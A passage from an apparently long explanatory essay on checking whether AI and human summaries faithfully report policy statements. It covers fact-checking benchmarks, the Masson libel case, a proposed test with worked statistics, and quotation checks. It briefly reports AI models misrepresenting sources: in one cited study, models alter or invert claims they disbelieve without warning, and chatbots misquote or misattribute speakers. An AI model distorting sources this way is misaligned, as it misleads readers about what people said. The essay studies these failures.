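LLM-AggreFact, a public benchmark for such checkers, has 29,320 test claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. It scores checkers by **balanced accuracy**, the average of the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. A checker that accepted every claim would score 50%.

Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, report 79.5% for their system, which asks several models about each part of a claim and combines the answers. This matches the best score on the public leaderboard in mid-November 2026. They founded the company that sells GauntletScore, but they released its answers so that others can check the result. The table shows the system's average over the benchmark's 11 collections and its results on the three closest to political reporting.

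| Material | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 11 collections | 81.9% | 77.2% |
| Summaries of news articles, several sentences long | 95.0% | 57.9% |
| Summaries of media interviews | 91.3% | 58.1% |
| Summaries of council meetings | 88.1% | 72.7% |

The figure for news is uncertain because that collection has only 57 unsupported claims, of which GauntletScore caught 33. One of the models it uses caught only 21 on its own. Some of the improvement came from checking one sentence at a time, which makes a single wrong detail easier to find. However, a checker still needs the surrounding text to catch an error like Costa's misplaced complaint.

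False alarms are also a problem when most sentences are right. Suppose 100 of 1,000 summary sentences are unsupported. At GauntletScore's average error rates, an official would get about 77 correct warnings and 163 false ones, and would miss 23 errors. GauntletScore is still useful for choosing what to read, but not for deciding what to publish.

None of these figures measures how well a checker detects a changed hedge, because the benchmark mixes all kinds of error. Belem and colleagues came close to testing this. They had models edit scientific findings slightly to make one version more certain and another less, then ran an older program that scores how certain a sentence sounds. It gave clearly lower scores to many of the weakened versions, but its typical score barely changed for the strengthened ones, partly because it had already scored the originals as highly certain. The program was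 not an entailment checker, so the result doesn't transfer directly, but it shows that a tool can work well on changes in one direction and miss most errors in the other. Anyone who buys a checker should test it on both.

Other tests have found similar weaknesses. *Faithful by Design* (2026) reports that entailment scores did not reliably detect unsupported claims in summaries of clinical trials, because a claim can be missing from the source without contradicting it. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025), checkers changed their scores when researchers reworded a summary without changing its meaning, especially when the rewording used a logically equivalent negation. That matters in politics, where "opposes the bill" and "does not support the bill" are worded similarly but mean different things. Cunningham and colleagues found that two common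 measures of text similarity penalised paraphrasing more than leaving out a speaker or swapping two speakers' positions.

Stricter instructions can catch more of these errors, but they can also make a model reject consistent summaries. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) describes a checklist that a model uses to judge summaries of conversations. One revision stopped the model from passing summaries that presented one side of a speaker's mixed view as the whole view. This revision and other changes made in the same round reduced the pass rate for consistent summaries from 78.4% to 54.9%.

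### No material change of meaning

The US Supreme Court considered how far a writer may alter someone's words in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991). Jeffrey Masson, a psychoanalyst, had sued for libel over a 1983 *New Yorker* article by Janet Malcolm, which quoted him in passages that did not match anything in more than 40 hours of taped interviews. The Court held that deliberately altering a public figure's words does not amount to knowing falsehood unless it "results in a material change in the meaning conveyed by the statement".

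The Court rejected both a stricter rule and a looser one. Masson wanted every deliberate change beyond grammar and syntax to count as false. The justices replied that reporters who work from notes cannot reproduce every word, and that only the effect on meaning can distinguish tidying up from other changes. The appeals court had protected any quotation that was a "rational interpretation" of an ambiguous remark. The justices rejected this rule because readers expect words in quotation marks to be the speaker's own, not the writer's interpretation.

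Malcolm quoted Masson as saying that he changed his middle name because "it sounded better". On tape he had said that he "just liked it", and the Court considered the difference immaterial. She also quoted him as calling himself an "intellectual gigolo", but on tape he had said that he was "much too junior" for senior analysts to be seen with. The Court thought a jury could find a material change in that passage and four others.

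One of those passages omitted part of Masson's account. He said a senior colleague had urged him to accept his dismissal in silence, arguing that it was the honourable thing to do and that the archives might take him back later. Masson commented that his colleague "had the wrong man". The article left out the possible return to his job, so Masson appeared to be rejecting an appeal to honour rather than an inducement.

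Masson eventually lost. According to Middle Tennessee State University's article *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, a jury found some of the quotations false and one defamatory, but decided that Malcolm had not been reckless enough for libel. Few misreported policy positions would damage a reputation enough for a libel case anyway. But the Court's test of meaning is still useful outside libel cases, because it applies equally to softening and strengthening a statement. An editor can ask whether the change would give readers a different impression. In Perplexity's misquotation of the union leader Sharon Graham, replacing "savage" with "drastic" probably wouldn't change the impression, but replacing "mitigation" with "compensation" would.

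The test has two weaknesses. Reasonable people will disagree about what is material, as the judges in Masson's case did. And a summary that never mentions a speaker passes the test, because it has not altered any of their words.

The Associated Press has a stricter rule than the Court's. Its reporters may not alter quotations, even to correct grammar. They should paraphrase an unclear quotation accurately or, if they can't, leave it out. This rule also suits software better, since a program can check whether the wording matches but cannot settle whether a difference matters.

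### Do the people summarised accept the result?

Speakers know what they meant, so they are obvious judges of a summary that attributes positions to them. For summaries of many people's opinions, researchers have come closest to this standard with DeliberationBank, a collection of opinions and ratings described in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025). The researchers collected written opinions from 3,000 Americans, 300 on each of ten questions. Half of the questions had two sides, such as whether to accept more refugees, and half were open, such as how AI had changed the person's life. Five models wrote 750 summaries of these opinions. Another 4,500 people then each wrote their own opinion and rated one summary from 1 to 5 on four dimensions.

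| Dimension | What the rater judged |
|---|---|
| Representativeness | How well the summary reflected the rater's own view |
| Informativeness | How much useful information it gave |
| Neutrality | Whether it was balanced and unbiased |
| Policy approval | Whether the rater would let policymakers use it for decisions |

The raters judged summaries of other people's opinions, so a low score for representativeness could mean either that the summary was bad or that none of the opinions behind it resembled the rater's. The second would often happen, because some summaries covered only ten opinions.

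The researchers trained a small model, DeliberationJudge, to predict the ratings. Its predictions correlated at about 0.48 with people's ratings, where 1 would be perfect, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model. DeliberationJudge's predictions may be good enough to compare two summarisers' average performance, but they are a poor guide to whether a particular person would accept a particular summary.

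DeliberationJudge then scored summaries by 18 models on a scale from 0 to 1. The averages ranged from 0.55 for the smallest model to 0.62 for GPT-5 mini. These scores correspond to about 3.4 and 4.0 on the raters' five-point scale.

To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked participants whether they thought their view differed from most Americans'. On tariffs, those who said yes scored up to 0.08 lower for representativeness than everyone else, or about 0.6 points on the five-point scale. On how AI had changed people's lives, the gap was about 0.02. The researchers also used software to pick out opinions with unusual content. Across all ten questions, these scored 0.036 lower on average, while randomly chosen groups of the same size differed by 0.001.

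The gap is consistent, but it doesn't prove the summaries were unfair. A summary that gives each view space in proportion to its support will resemble a rare opinion less than a common one, and someone who holds the rare opinion may rate the summary lower even if it reports their view correctly. DeliberationBank also has no human-written summaries, so it cannot show whether human summarisers would leave a smaller gap.

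Speakers may also reject a summary because it is accurate. Masson originally complained about more passages than the Court considered, but dropped some after the tapes showed that he had said nearly the same thing. A company that lobbies against safety rules might likewise object to being described that way, but accept a summary in which it "supports balanced oversight". A speaker's approval is therefore weak evidence that a summary is faithful, and an objection is only a reason to check the summary again.

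It is better to ask speakers for corrections than for approval. They would mark the words they object to and cite the passage in their statement that contradicts them. Someone independent would then judge each objection against the text. If a speaker has changed their mind or expressed themselves badly, the summariser can add the new view with its date but should not change the account of the original statement. This wouldn't always produce a single answer. For example, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark both signed the Statement on Superintelligence, but they would probably correct the word "ban" in opposite directions.

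### A test for AI-policy statements

No published benchmark appears to compare people's and models' summaries of real policy statements and record the direction of each change. The nearest is *Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026), which used 112 debate propositions, including "The use of AI should be abandoned". A model wrote an argument from one of five stances, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". The same model then had to identify the stance from the argument alone.

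None of the nine models recovered more than 70% of the stances with the default instructions. GPT-5.4 recovered 59% overall, with more than 98% for the two strongest stances but less than 15% for plain "agree" and "disagree". A common error was reading "agree" as "agree strongly". When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 more reasoning effort and told it to check its work, it recovered 77.5%.

This apparent strengthening may come from the arguments themselves. A model told to agree with a higher fuel tax may write as forceful a case as one told to agree strongly, and then no reader could tell the two apart. The benchmark also has no real speakers and no conditions that a summary could drop, and its comparison with human readers covers only one proposition.

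A better test would start with 200 real statements on AI policy from companies, unions, researchers and politicians. The organisers would pick them at random from a consultation or a parliamentary record, because a model may have learned the headlines about famous ones. Two people would independently mark the speaker, action, object, conditions and strength in each statement, and settle any differences before seeing a summary.

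A start-up association might write, "The government should consider requiring developers of the largest models to publish safety tests, once an international standard exists." A summariser might turn this into "The start-up association says the government should require AI developers to publish safety tests."

| Part | Statement | Summary | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Start-up association | Start-up association | No change |
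| Action | Publish safety tests | Publish safety tests | No change |
| Object | Developers of the largest models | AI developers | Stronger |
| Conditions | Once an international standard exists | None | Stronger |
| Strength | Should consider requiring | Should require | Stronger |

People and models would summarise every statement with the same instructions and length limit. Several people should write the human summaries, since one person's habits may not be typical. Raters would compare each summary with its statement without knowing who wrote the summary. To check for changes in strength, they could also judge which of two unlabelled texts sounds more demanding, so that they could not favour the answer they expected. Naming the wrong speaker doesn't make a position stronger or weaker, so raters would count those errors separately. They would also note whether each change is material,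 because replacing "may" with "might" shouldn't count as much as dropping a condition.

The organisers should plant some altered summaries, half strengthened and half softened, to find out whether the raters notice both kinds equally well. If raters catch 90% of the strengthened ones and 60% of the softened ones, a summariser that makes both errors equally often would look biased towards strengthening.

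The statements should also include factual claims that a model is likely to reject. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave models 940 pairs of documents that differed only in the main claim, with one version that the model probably believed and one that it probably did not. Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarised about 99% of the believable versions faithfully but only 67% of the others, with refusals counted as failures. Some other models often reported the opposite of the claim without any warning. Given a plain request, every model summarised political and other subjective material faithfully about 87% of the time or more. A policy statement usually combines a demand with a factual claim that supports it, so a model might report the demand correctly but alter the claim.

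### What the results could establish

Suppose the test produced these invented results for the strength of the demand.

| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 200 | 200 |
| Changed the strength | 40 (20%) | 20 (10%) |
| Made it stronger | 30 | 12 |
| Made it weaker | 10 | 8 |
| Share of changes that made it stronger | 75% | 60% |

The models changed the strength of a demand twice as often as people did. The difference is 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 17, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Strengthening accounts for 18 of the models' 20 extra changes. The models strengthened a demand in 15% of their summaries, and people did so in 6% of theirs.

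A **sign test** shows whether the changes lean in one direction. If a model were equally likely to strengthen and to soften, its 40 changes would be like 40 tosses of a fair coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10, in either direction, is

*p* = 2 × [C(40, 30) + C(40, 31) + … + C(40, 40)] / 2⁴⁰ ≈ 0.002,

where C(40, 30) is the number of ways to get 30 heads in 40 tosses. The models' lean towards strengthening is therefore very unlikely to be chance. For people, the same calculation with 12 and 8 gives about 0.50, so their changes are consistent with no lean at all.

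These results don't establish that the models' errors are more one-sided than people's. The human result comes from only 20 changes, too few to rule out a considerable lean. Comparing 75% with 60% gives a *p* of about 0.23, so a gap of that size could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, the organisers would need about 150 changes from each group. At the human rate of 10%, that means about 1,500 human summaries.

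The answer also depends on how the organisers define one-sidedness. They could subtract the number of softened summaries from the number of strengthened ones and divide by all 200, which gives a net shift of 10% for the models and 2% for people. If we treat the two sets of summaries as independent, that difference has a *p* of about 0.04, which many researchers would accept as significant. The net shift is closer to what a reader experiences, while the share of changes is more useful for understanding how a summariser goes wrong. The organisers should choose one measure before they see the results.

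Because both groups summarised the same statements, the organisers could compare the error rates more reliably by pairing the two summaries of each statement. Suppose a model and a person both changed the strength of the same eight statements. The model alone then changed 32 and the person alone changed 12, and a sign test on those counts gives a *p* of about 0.004. Zahraei and colleagues used this method, known as McNemar's test. For the model with the smallest gap, 70 pairs differed in one direction and 35 in the other, which gives a *p* of about 0.0009.

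With these numbers, the test would establish amplification in frequency for the models, summarisers and kind of statement it covered. It would not measure how many readers see each error. Measuring flattening or missing speakers in aggregate summaries requires other tools, such as coverage scores and argument networks.

### Checks before and after publication

Without waiting for such a test, an organisation can make its summaries easier to check by linking every attributed claim to the passage behind it, as the definition by Rashkin and colleagues requires. A link to a whole document is much less useful, since few readers will search 40 pages for one sentence. The link should also show the sentences around the passage, because a condition on a demand often comes just before or after it.

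Officials also need a list that matches each submission to the summary sentences that report its main point, because links from the summary to its sources cannot show what was left out. They can then read the submissions that have no matching sentence and decide whether the omission matters.

Quotations are the easiest part of a summary to check by machine. A program can search the source for the exact words, ignoring only differences in spacing and the style of quotation marks. It should then confirm that the named speaker said them. When ChatGPT attributed a minister's description of the minerals deal to President Zelensky, the quotation would have passed the first check and failed the second. Neither check works on translated quotations. A person also still has to read the context, since an exact quotation can mislead. Courts are moving towards such human checks. Hobbs and Hinson report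 that in September 2026 the Tenth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, proposed requiring a person to verify the quotations and citations in any filing prepared with generative AI.

Having speakers review summaries of what they said takes longer, but it can catch errors of meaning that software misses. Masson said he asked to see the passages that quoted him and never heard back from the magazine, which its fact-checker disputed. A ministry with 32 expert reports could easily send each expert the sentences about their advice and allow a week for corrections. With 10,000 submissions, it would be more practical to show people a summary as they submit, as Greater Cambridge's planners do. If the ministry rejects a correction, it can publish the objection beside the summary so readers can compare both with the original.

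A chatbot cannot consult a politician before every answer, so its developer has to rely on automatic quotation checks and links to the source passages. If the check cannot find a quotation in the source, the chatbot should paraphrase the passage without quotation marks or leave the quotation out.
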